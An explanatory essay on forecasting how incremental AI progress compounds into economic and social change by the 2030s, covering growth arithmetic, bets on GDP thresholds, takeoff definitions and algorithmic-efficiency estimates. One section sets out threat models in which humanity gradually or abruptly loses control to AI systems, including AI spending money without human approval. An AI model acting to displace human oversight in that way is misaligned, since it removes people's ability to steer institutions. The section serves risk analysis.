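# Forecasting how small AI advances add up over ten years

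## The claim that small gains add up

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Its best-known products are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text, computer code and other office work on request. Developers release new versions every few months, and most are somewhat better than the last.

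Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this will change society over the next ten years. A common position is that no single release or discovery will remake the economy, but that a long run of modest improvements will have done something close to it by the 2030s. The economist Robin Hanson has held a version of this about innovation in general, most of whose value he traces to many small improvements. Written out for AI, the claim has four steps:

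1. AI systems get better at many things, by a modest amount each time.
2. These gains combine into something much larger than any one of them.
3. People and firms put the better systems to use, and change how they work in order to do so.
4. Society is very different as a result.

Someone can accept the first step and reject any of the others. The second step is less obvious than it looks. Suppose five improvements each make the same piece of work 10% more productive. Each one multiplies what the earlier ones achieved, so together they give 1.1⁵, a gain of 61%, rather than the 50% that addition would give. Now suppose ten improvements of 10% each affect a different tenth of the work. The whole job becomes only 10% more productive. Both cases involve many small gains, and a reader could not tell them apart from a list of the gains alone.

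New AI capabilities take time to affect the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps: a capability first exists, products and workflows include it, and it measurably affects productivity or jobs. In American factories, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first adoption. The gains from AI may well come faster, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different steps.

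### The arithmetic of compounding

Compounding is growth in which each gain multiplies the total already reached. Something that grows at a rate *g* per year for *n* years ends up (1+*g*)ⁿ times its original size.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 30 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 times | 1.35 times | 70 years |
| 2.5% | 1.28 times | 2.10 times | 28 years |
| 7% | 1.97 times | 7.61 times | 10 years |
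| 30% | 13.8 times | 2,620 times | 2.6 years |

The United States is a little below the second row. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts long-run US growth at a stable 2% or so a year over the past 150 years. At 7% a year, an economy doubles in a decade. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls growth in world output "explosive" when it exceeds the rate in the last row, and the word seems fair given the figure in the 30-year column.

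Over ten years, compounding adds very little at low growth rates. An economy growing 2.5% a year expands by 28% with compounding and 25% without it. At 30% a year, the economy grows to nearly fourteen times its original size with compounding, but only four times without it. Compounding can therefore produce a large change within a decade only if the gains are larger or there are many small ones each year.

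A level is how large something is at a given date, and a growth rate is how fast it grows per year. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, it has risen by half a percentage point, which is a quarter of its original rate.

People often confuse a higher level of output with a higher growth rate, and over ten years the two can be impossible to tell apart. In one hypothetical economy, AI produces a one-time 5% productivity gain, spread evenly over ten years. Annual growth is about 2.5% instead of 2% during that decade, then returns to 2%. In a second hypothetical economy, the extra half point is permanent. At year ten the two economies are the same size. At year thirty the first is still 5% larger than it would have been without AI, and the second is 16% larger.

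Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. In the usual accounting,

growth of output = growth of TFP + *α* × growth of capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour,

where *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often put at about a third. Economists measure the other terms and take TFP as what remains. A boom in data-centre construction can therefore raise output for some years through the capital term, without anyone having become better at producing anything. Labour productivity, the measure in most news reports, is simpler: output per hour worked. It grew by about 1.5% a year in the United States during the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004. An extra half point would thus make up about a third of the lost ground.

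### Cowen's half a percentage point

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) estimates that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point, though he calls this "very much a guess". He writes that compounding will make the world very different in a few decades, but that people who do not follow such matters closely will not necessarily notice huge changes from one year to the next.

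He had reached nearly the same number in an August 2023 newspaper column, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*. The column gave a range of a quarter to half a percentage point. Income per person in the United States was then approaching $80,000. In his example, it would reach about $215,000 in fifty years if it grew 2% a year, and about $275,000 if it grew 2.5%. He took comfort from the Industrial Revolution, whose growth rates look unimpressive today. Britain grew by about 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780, and by about 2.4% in its strongest stretch, from 1831 to 1873. The Industrial Revolution was a revolution because growth lasted so long. An economy that grows 2.4% a year for those 42 years becomes 2.7 times as large.

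Cowen is as optimistic about the technology as the people who build it. His argument is about the economy that will use it. The less productive parts of an economy tend to take up a growing share of it, and many of them, including government and the sectors it subsidises, will be slow to use AI well. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of drug approval will limit progress. Where people and machines work together, the weakest performer often sets the pace, and before long that will be the person. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. Finally, American growth has stayed near 2% through many upheavals, for reasons nobody fully understands, so he distrusts any forecast far from that rate.

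Cowen's estimate has not changed much since. According to a summary of his keynote in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he again expects growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%, with "human bottlenecks" as the limit. This is consistent with his reasoning, since better models do not loosen the constraints he has in mind. The estimate is also hard to test, because recessions, recoveries and measurement errors can each move a single year's growth by more than half a point.

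Cowen's extra half point of annual growth would not produce a large change by the 2030s. If the economy grows 2.5% a year instead of 2% for ten years, it ends up about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been. In his own example, an income of $80,000 rises to roughly $102,400 instead of $97,500. After fifty years, the extra half point makes income 28% higher, but ordinary growth at 2% still accounts for more than two-thirds of the rise from $80,000 to $275,000. If income is the measure, the world would be very different in a few decades mostly because of ordinary growth.

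One way to defend the claim is to assume faster gains. For the economy to be 50% larger after ten years than it would have been with 2% growth, growth would have to average about 6.2% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be at some date, then working out the growth rate that implies. Someone who expects incomes to double in fifteen years is forecasting growth of 4.7% a year, which would be extraordinary, though it sounds modest. Moll and Imas add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight. If it stayed at 2% for the first five of the fifteen years, for example, it would have to average 6.1% over the other ten for incomes to double.

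The other way is to measure something besides output. Cowen does this in passing in his column when he imagines a world in which most cancers are cured in 30 years rather than 70 or 80. Few people would call that a small change, whatever its effect on income. The Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that gains in health or clean energy could matter more for human well-being than anything AI does to total growth. The economist Philip Trammell thinks the link between output and prosperity is weak over a couple of decades. He writes that if we were offered two possible futures at random, we should often hope for the one in which output grew more slowly.

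In a set of slides, Jones raises the possibility that the great inventions of the past kept growth from slowing, and that AI is the latest of them. If so, the baseline without AI is falling growth, and small gains could add up to a good deal even if measured growth stayed at 2%.

### Faster views, slower views and thresholds

Many people who run or work in AI companies expect far more than half a point, and Moll and Imas collect some of their forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay "Situational Awareness", allows for 30% and beyond within the decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Growth of 10% a year would multiply output by 2.6 in a decade and 15% would multiply it by four, so either rate would easily count as "large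 by the 2030s". Economic theory allows for such growth. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer holds back growth, and Moll and Imas show that a textbook model then produces explosive growth from inputs that look fairly unremarkable. They nonetheless think growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They also suspect that people inside the industry extrapolate from their immediate surroundings. Elon Musk has made a forecast that can be tested sooner. According to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), he expects American growth of more than 4% in 2027.

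Amodei expects change to be gradual, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, but gradual change can still be fast. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he described two smooth curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy, and called the pace "Not instant, not slow". The spread takes time because even eager companies have to put a new tool through legal and security checks and teach thousands of employees to use it. Yet by his figures, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He concedes that such a curve cannot continue forever, and one company's sales are weak evidence about a whole economy, but they do show that a change can be smooth and very fast. The bottom row of the table shows this too, with the same growth rate every year.

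Others expect a large change over several decades. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", and Jones. Jones thinks growth could accelerate, but that the big gains must wait until machines have taken over the great majority of the weak links, the slow or unautomated steps that limit a whole process. As a precedent, he observes in a passage that the Conversable Economist quotes that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed at about 2%. According to the Jones slides, electricity and computers changed the economy over 50 years, and AI could take 30 and still have a large effect. On this view, the full effect would not be visible by the 2030s.

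Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, often argues that people overrate the near-term effects of AI. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he gives the other half of Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His argument is about thresholds. Starting from 100 patients, a virus that infects 0.9 new people per patient causes 12 new cases in the twentieth round of infection and eventually dies out, while one that infects 1.1 causes 673 and can sweep through a population. The difference between the two rates is small, but because they lie on either side of 1, compounding shrinks one outbreak and grows the other.

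His threshold for AI is adaptability. When past inventions made a job obsolete, people moved to work that no machine could do yet. If AI could learn the new work faster than people can retrain for it, they could no longer do that. He calls what might follow the "Unrecognizable Age". It would require AI that matches people at practically everything, including judgement and taste, robots nearly as good as people at physical work, and big advances in materials and manufacturing. To show how such a world might get around Cowen's sort of bottleneck, he imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building copies of themselves, with no permits to obtain and no workforce to retrain. Their number doubles every year to reach 10 million by 2065, then doubles every six months to reach ten trillion by 2075.

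Newman expects AI to cross the threshold in "decades" and thinks the whole transformation likely within 50 years, so he is not making a forecast for the 2030s. But if he is right, the effects of AI on the economy before the threshold would be a poor guide to the effects after it, and ten years of small measured gains would be weak evidence against him. He has less evidence that the threshold is near, citing the growing range of problems to which people apply AI, the scale of investment, and how far computers have come since 1975. A reader who replied to the essay objected that AI has not been improving by becoming more adaptable, since a user whose model fails at a task can seldom retrain it and has to wait for the next model. On this view, AI progress is another series of separate gains, each arriving with a new release.

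## Deciding what would count as large change

A forecast that society will be "very different" or "unrecognizable" is hard to prove wrong, because in 2036 the forecaster can point to whatever has changed and a sceptic to whatever has not. A testable forecast needs a quantity, a threshold, a date, a data source and a probability. "AI will transform the economy by the 2030s" might become "There is a 15% chance that real gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States will be at least 50% higher in 2036 than in 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis." Real GDP is the total value of the goods and services a country produces, adjusted for inflation. Everything in that forecast except the probability is part of the resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the forecast came true. If the outcome doesn't happen, that counts much more against a forecaster who gave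 it a 90% chance than against one who gave it 15%.

A forecast can include a date and percentages without defining what would count as large change. For *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) surveyed technology experts for Elon University about life with AI a decade on. They invited more than 2,000 people between December 2024 and February 2025, and 301 answered at least one question. One question was about the "magnitude of overall change" by 2035 in how people think and behave as they adapt to advanced AI. Of those who answered it, 23% expected dramatic change, 38% "deep and meaningful" change, 31% moderate change, 5% minor change and 3% no noticeable change.

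Anderson and Rainie say that the sample was not random. At most about 15% of the people they invited took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the 61% who chose the top two answers may not represent experts in general. The vague wording of the answers is a worse problem, and a perfect sample would not fix it. Two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether the change was "moderate" or "deep", and no data would settle it. The more specific questions are easier to repair. For example, half the respondents expected people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex ideas to change more for the worse than for the better. A forecaster could replace that question with one about the average score on a difficult reading test, given to a representative sample of adults now and again in 2035.

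### Choosing the level first

The threshold is where forecasters most easily mislead themselves, which is why Moll and Imas start from a level of income. If people will be *L* times as rich in *n* years, the growth rate is

*g* = *L*^(1/*n*) − 1.

The 4.7% a year for a doubling in 15 years comes from this formula. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. The table applies the formula to several levels. Its last column again assumes growth of 2% a year for the first five of the 15 years.

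| Income compared with today | Annual growth over 10 years | Annual growth over 15 years | Annual growth in years 6–15 after a slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.1% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | 7.2% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| 4 times | 14.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% |
| 10 times | 25.9% | 16.6% | 24.7% |

The conversion also works in reverse, turning other people's annual growth forecasts into ten-year totals. Tim Harford collects several forecasts in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025). The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. ARK Invest, an investment manager, considers 7% growth plausible, and the research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% once certain preconditions are met. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would leave the economy about 1% larger than it would otherwise be.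 Growth of 7% would double it, and growth of 20% would make it six times as large. Seeing the sixfold increase may help a reader judge whether 20% annual growth is plausible.

A comparison of levels ten years apart is also much less sensitive to recessions and rebounds than a single year's growth is, provided that neither the first nor the last year falls in a slump.

### The bet on 15% growth

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that he and four others agreed on the social network X in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each on the same side as MacAskill, and Andrew Ho bet $100,000 against each of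 them. The bets total $60,000 for fast growth and $240,000 against it.

At these odds of 4 to 1, the break-even probability is 20%. People should expect to profit by betting on fast growth if they think it is more likely than that, and by taking Moll's side if they think it is less likely. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner whether or not growth is fast. If explosive growth would make the bettors rich anyway, their winnings would matter less to them, and they would need to think it more than 20% likely before betting on it was worthwhile.

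Most of the remaining terms prevent someone from winning on a technicality:

- The comparison is with the highest quarter on record up to a year earlier. Suppose that output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a slump and reaches 102 a year later. It has grown by 16%, but it stands only 2% above the old peak, so the fast-growth side does not win.
- The population figure includes human beings only, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as well.
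- The data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the bet settles as soon as the bureau publishes a qualifying quarter. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions do not reopen the bet.
- If the bureau abandons the series or the parties dispute the result, a neutral arbiter decides.

Others have apparently joined the bet since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relays an account by the economist Arnold Kling in which Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won. In that account, Dwarkesh Patel is on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson is on Moll's. The August terms don't include the new names or the larger stakes.

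A win for the fast-growth side would be strong evidence against Moll's baseline of 4–5% growth, and against every slower view. It would not prove that AI caused the growth, since the bet depends only on GDP, or that the growth would last. A win for Moll would show much less. Moll would win if income per person grew by 2% a year from 2027 to 2033, but also if it grew by 14% a year and reached two and a half times its starting level. Someone who gave fast growth a 20% chance should already expect to lose the bet, so losing should not change their mind much.

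The threshold is half of Davidson's 30% a year for "explosive" growth, and it applies to one country rather than the whole world. Two other bets use different criteria. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, reproduces the terms of one between Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI might supercharge growth, and Ted Sanders, who doubts it. Barnett wins if, by 2043, either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Energy is a useful second measure because it has physical units and does not depend on how statisticians adjust for prices.

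Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who wanted to capture the idea that "stuff is going to get extremely crazy" because of AI. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the bet covers both a catastrophe that halves world output and a boom that lifts it well above trend. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every previous 20-year period in history. Comparing a threshold with past periods is a good check, because an event that happens in most decades would be poor evidence that AI had done something unusual.

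### Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days, but those durations don't establish when a takeoff begins or ends. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be slow and defined "slow" using only figures for world output. His definition, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, is that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, output will double over eight years before it doubles over two.

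Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" is faster than the growth Moll is betting against. Christiano expects this order mainly because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse version of a very capable AI first, and even that version would transform the economy.

The statement would be false if world output doubled in a single year with no four-year doubling before it. But it gives the order of two events without a date, so nobody could ever settle it if output never doubled within a year. A forecast for the 2030s would need a deadline, for example, that the first four-year doubling will be complete by the end of 2039.

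Steady progress in AI might also fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts small, it can grow very quickly for years before it much affects the total. In an example with invented numbers, the AI part begins at 0.1% of the size of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output then grows by 3%, 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142% in successive years. Within a few years, the economy goes from ordinary growth to more than doubling in a single year, even though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout.

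The same illustration shows that the definition is ambiguous. The first four-year doubling ends after about 4.9 years, and the first one-year doubling runs from about 4.6 to 5.6 years. The four-year doubling therefore ends after the one-year doubling starts but before it finishes. Whether this takeoff was slow depends on whether "before" means before the start or before the end of the one-year doubling. Two people who had bet on it would have to argue about what "before" means or find an arbiter.

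### What GDP leaves out

All these tests rely mainly on output, and the most important effects of AI might come before output changes. Daniel Kokotajlo argues this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Speeding up the world economy takes years, because firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. A political or military takeover might take less time. As a precedent, he notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, long before world growth really picked up around 1850.

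A commenter objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by then, since Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent was weaker than he had thought, but his argument does not depend on it. If one set of capabilities speeds up growth and another allows a takeover, there is no strong reason to expect both effects in the same year.

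GDP is also an imperfect measure of how well off people are, for reasons that Trammell sets out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. In the measure he works from, growth in real consumption is an average of how fast the quantity of each good grows, weighted by the share of spending that goes to it:

*g* = *σ*₁*g*₁ + *σ*₂*g*₂ + … + *σ*ₙ*g*ₙ,

where *σ* is a good's share of spending and *g* is its growth. If a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total. A free chatbot has a share of zero, so it adds nothing, however many people rely on it. The same is true of a meal cooked at home. Better quality raises the figure only if statisticians adjust for it: a more accurate diagnosis at the same price otherwise looks like the same diagnosis.

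Trammell thinks economists could in principle correct for free goods, housework and health by putting a value on them. New kinds of goods are harder. In an example adapted from his, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 4% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. The number of concerts grows by only 1% a year, but people like them so much that they come to spend half their money on them. Measured growth falls to 2.5%, although people are better off with music than without it. If AI leads to many new goods of this kind, life could improve a great deal with little sign of it in the growth figures.

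Even a perfect measure of total output would not show who receives it, how many people have jobs, or whether people still decide what the economy produces. If a country's income doubled and the richest 1% took the entire gain, GDP per person would still double.

### Gradual disempowerment

In most accounts of how humanity might lose control to AI, there is a moment when it happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that no such moment is necessary. Their case has six steps:

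1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote, choose what to buy and otherwise steer them on purpose, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. If AI does more of that work, institutions will need people less, and people will also find it harder to steer them.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
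5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that grows rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, for example, and so influence both the law and public opinion.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to secure basic necessities.

The argument depends most on the third step, and governments provide the clearest example. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive. A state that needs soldiers and police cannot treat their families too badly. If AI companies provided most of the state's revenue and machines did most of the policing, both constraints would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

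This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. A company that requires human approval for each decision may lose business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People could even grow richer for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. GDP might rise quickly in either case.

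Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice what was happening and stop it, because those who gained from automation would have growing means to resist, and rising prosperity could hide the problem. Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money, which would protect incomes but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The comparison with oil is less conclusive than it first appears, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when they stop depending on taxpayers, at least if they still need people for everything else.

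People might also keep control by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues object that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their initial wealth. This example shows that owners can lose their position when growth is fast, but because the entrepreneurs were also human, it doesn't show that people in general can lose theirs.

Another objection is that AI progress might stall. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the gradual scenarios all assume that it continues without interruption. If it stalled while people were still necessary, the argument would not get past its third step. The tasks that only people can do, which are the bottlenecks that slow growth in Cowen's forecast, therefore also give institutions a reason to keep serving people.

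Kulveit and colleagues put no date on the process, but they quote an AI researcher, Andrew Critch, who does. He sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and he places most of that probability on control being lost between 2030 and 2040. His forecast is more alarming than most in this field. It includes a date and a probability, but no way to tell whether control has passed.

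Some of the necessary data exist. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70%. A large, lasting fall in either would be consistent with the argument but would not prove it, because workers could receive a smaller share and still have firm control of government through their votes. Rising wages would not be reassuring either, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow as AI spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.

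They therefore suggest more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of widely read or watched material created by people. For politics, they propose tracking AI's role in drafting policy and in the courts. Someone would have to start collecting most of these figures soon to provide a baseline for the 2030s.

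### Five statements in place of one

Five statements about the United States in 2036 can now replace the claim that society will be very different by the 2030s. The thresholds and probabilities below are illustrative, and a real forecaster would have to defend each one.

| Subject | Statement | Data source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Real GDP per person is at least 50% higher than in 2026 | Bureau of Economic Analysis | 15% |
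| Employment | Fewer than 70% of people aged 25–54 have a job, on average over the year | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 10% |
| Wealth | The richest 1% of households hold at least 40% of household wealth at the end of the year | Federal Reserve | 20% |
| Daily use | At least 60% of workers say they use AI at work every day | Gallup's survey of US workers | 60% |
| Human control | At least half of the 500 largest listed companies let AI systems commit $1 million or more without a person's approval | A new annual survey of those companies | 30% |

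The output threshold is set as a level, which implies growth of 4.1% a year. At 2% a year, income would be only 22% higher after ten years. The employment statement leaves out older people so that an ageing population cannot decide the result, and it uses a yearly average so that one bad month cannot either. About 80% of this age group has had a job in recent years. The statements on output, employment and wealth would all count a change even if AI had nothing to do with it, so a forecaster would need further evidence to credit AI.

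The statement about human control is the weakest. Companies may not know how much their systems decide, or may prefer not to say, and a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it would count as a person in charge. The statement is still better than no measure of control, because the other four could all turn out false while people handed one decision after another to AI systems.

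The forecaster also has to say in advance how many of the five statements must come true for society to count as very different, because two people who agree on every probability in the table could otherwise disagree about whether to expect such a society. If the statements were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one came true, a 10% chance that at least three did, and about a 1 in 1,900 chance that all five did. They are unlikely to be independent, because rapid progress in AI would make several of them more probable at once. That would raise the chance of all five and lower the chance of at least one, but the two chances would still be far apart.

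## Measuring the small gains

Researchers can check whether AI keeps improving by modest amounts more easily than whether society will change, because they can measure several kinds of improvement separately. The main ones are how much computing power developers use for training, how efficiently they use it, what they add after the main training, and the price of using the finished model.

### Four inputs

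Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. This growth comes partly from higher spending and partly from better chips. Hans Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the price of an operation fell about elevenfold between 2019 and 2024, or by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, spending on training a notable model must have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

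Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the old level with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Researchers often combine the first two inputs:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

A developer who triples efficiency can use 100 units of compute to train a model that would have needed 300 units under the old methods. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that efficiency triples every year.

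Post-training is what developers do to a model after it has learned from its main body of text, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it improves models each year, because companies publish too little about the computing power involved. Anson Ho collects the available figures in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A single technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and early reasoning models made gains equivalent to about 10 times more compute on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has suggested an overall rate of 3 times a year, but calls the figure informal and gives no reasoning for it.

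The price of use is what a customer pays for answers of a given quality. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses an estimate that better methods cut the cost of running openly available models by a factor of about 3 a year, not counting savings from cheaper hardware. If hardware also improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, the cost would fall by a factor of nearly 5 a year. Byrnes attributes most of the gain from better methods to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

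### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Other estimates are far higher than a tripling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, gives a main estimate of sixfold a year, and Aaron Scher (2025) found a median of 16-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, though he jokes about how easily it might change.

| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
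| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, second method | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide mainly because there is so little data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach full marks on most tests too soon for a long comparison. One method plots how much training compute models of similar ability needed, but with only a handful of models, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

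The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, so its estimate depends on the model's assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which he now says is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of that paper's estimate.

The estimates also differ in scope, since the 2024 figure covers only the main training and the later ones include some post-training. In all of them, researchers work out how much of the improvement more compute can explain and credit the remainder to better algorithms, much as economists do when they calculate TFP. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of this remainder comes from better training data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026)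 by comparing changes in model design since the 2019 language model GPT-2 with changes in training text. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

Hans Gundlach's figures suggest a smaller role for data, at least in small models. He finds that, with data and model size fixed, efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. Including progress in data raises the factor to about 2.2, and he suspects that part of the increase comes from using data more sensibly, for example by not training on the same pages ten times.

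### Multiplying the inputs

If compute grows 4.1-fold in a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12.3-fold. The table repeats this calculation for the three central estimates researchers quote most.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 times | 1,900 times | 280,000 times |
| 6 times | 25 times | 15,000 times | 9 million times |
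| 16 times | 66 times | 280,000 times | 1.2 billion times |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 5 after one year and more than 4,000 after five years. These numbers don't measure how many times more capable AI becomes. Each tenfold increase in effective compute is usually thought to add a roughly constant amount to a model's ability.

Multiplying more inputs makes it easy to count the same gain twice. Growth in training compute already includes the effect of cheaper chips, so a forecaster who lists them separately counts them again. Counting post-training twice causes a bigger error. Ho's guess of 10 times a year already includes post-training, so effective compute on his figures grows by 4.1 × 10 = 41 times a year. Multiplying again by Anthropic's figure of 3 times for post-training would give 123 times a year, and after five years the total would be 243 times too large.

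The price of using a model also overlaps with efficiency. When a small model can do the work of a large one, that level of capability becomes cheaper both to train and to run, so a forecaster who multiplies the two savings counts one improvement twice. Price affects how much people will use AI, but it does not belong in a calculation of how capable the best model is. Some cost figures already combine several kinds of improvement. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's standard had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That total includes gains from better chips, data and methods.

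Gains in the same category can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much individual changes to a language model improved its efficiency. Multiplied together, the separate gains come to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9, presumably because some of the changes fixed the same weaknesses.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a more basic objection to multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough compute to use it. Effective compute would then depend on whichever input was scarcer, so multiplying the two would give the wrong answer.

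### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of small gains comes from a contest to train a small language model in the least time. The model has 124 million parameters and must predict a set of web pages to a fixed standard. All entrants use the same training text and eight Nvidia chips of the same type. The founder's log in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) starts with a time of 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was 2.93 minutes, about fifteen times faster.

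If all 21 entries in the log had contributed equally, each would have made training about 14% faster. The first entry is only the starting point, however, so there were really 20 steps, with an average of nearly 15%. They varied a great deal:

| Speedup over the previous record | Number of steps | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 11 | 1.9 times |
| 10–20% | 4 | 1.6 times |
| Over 20% | 5 | 5.0 times |
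| All steps | 20 | 15.3 times |

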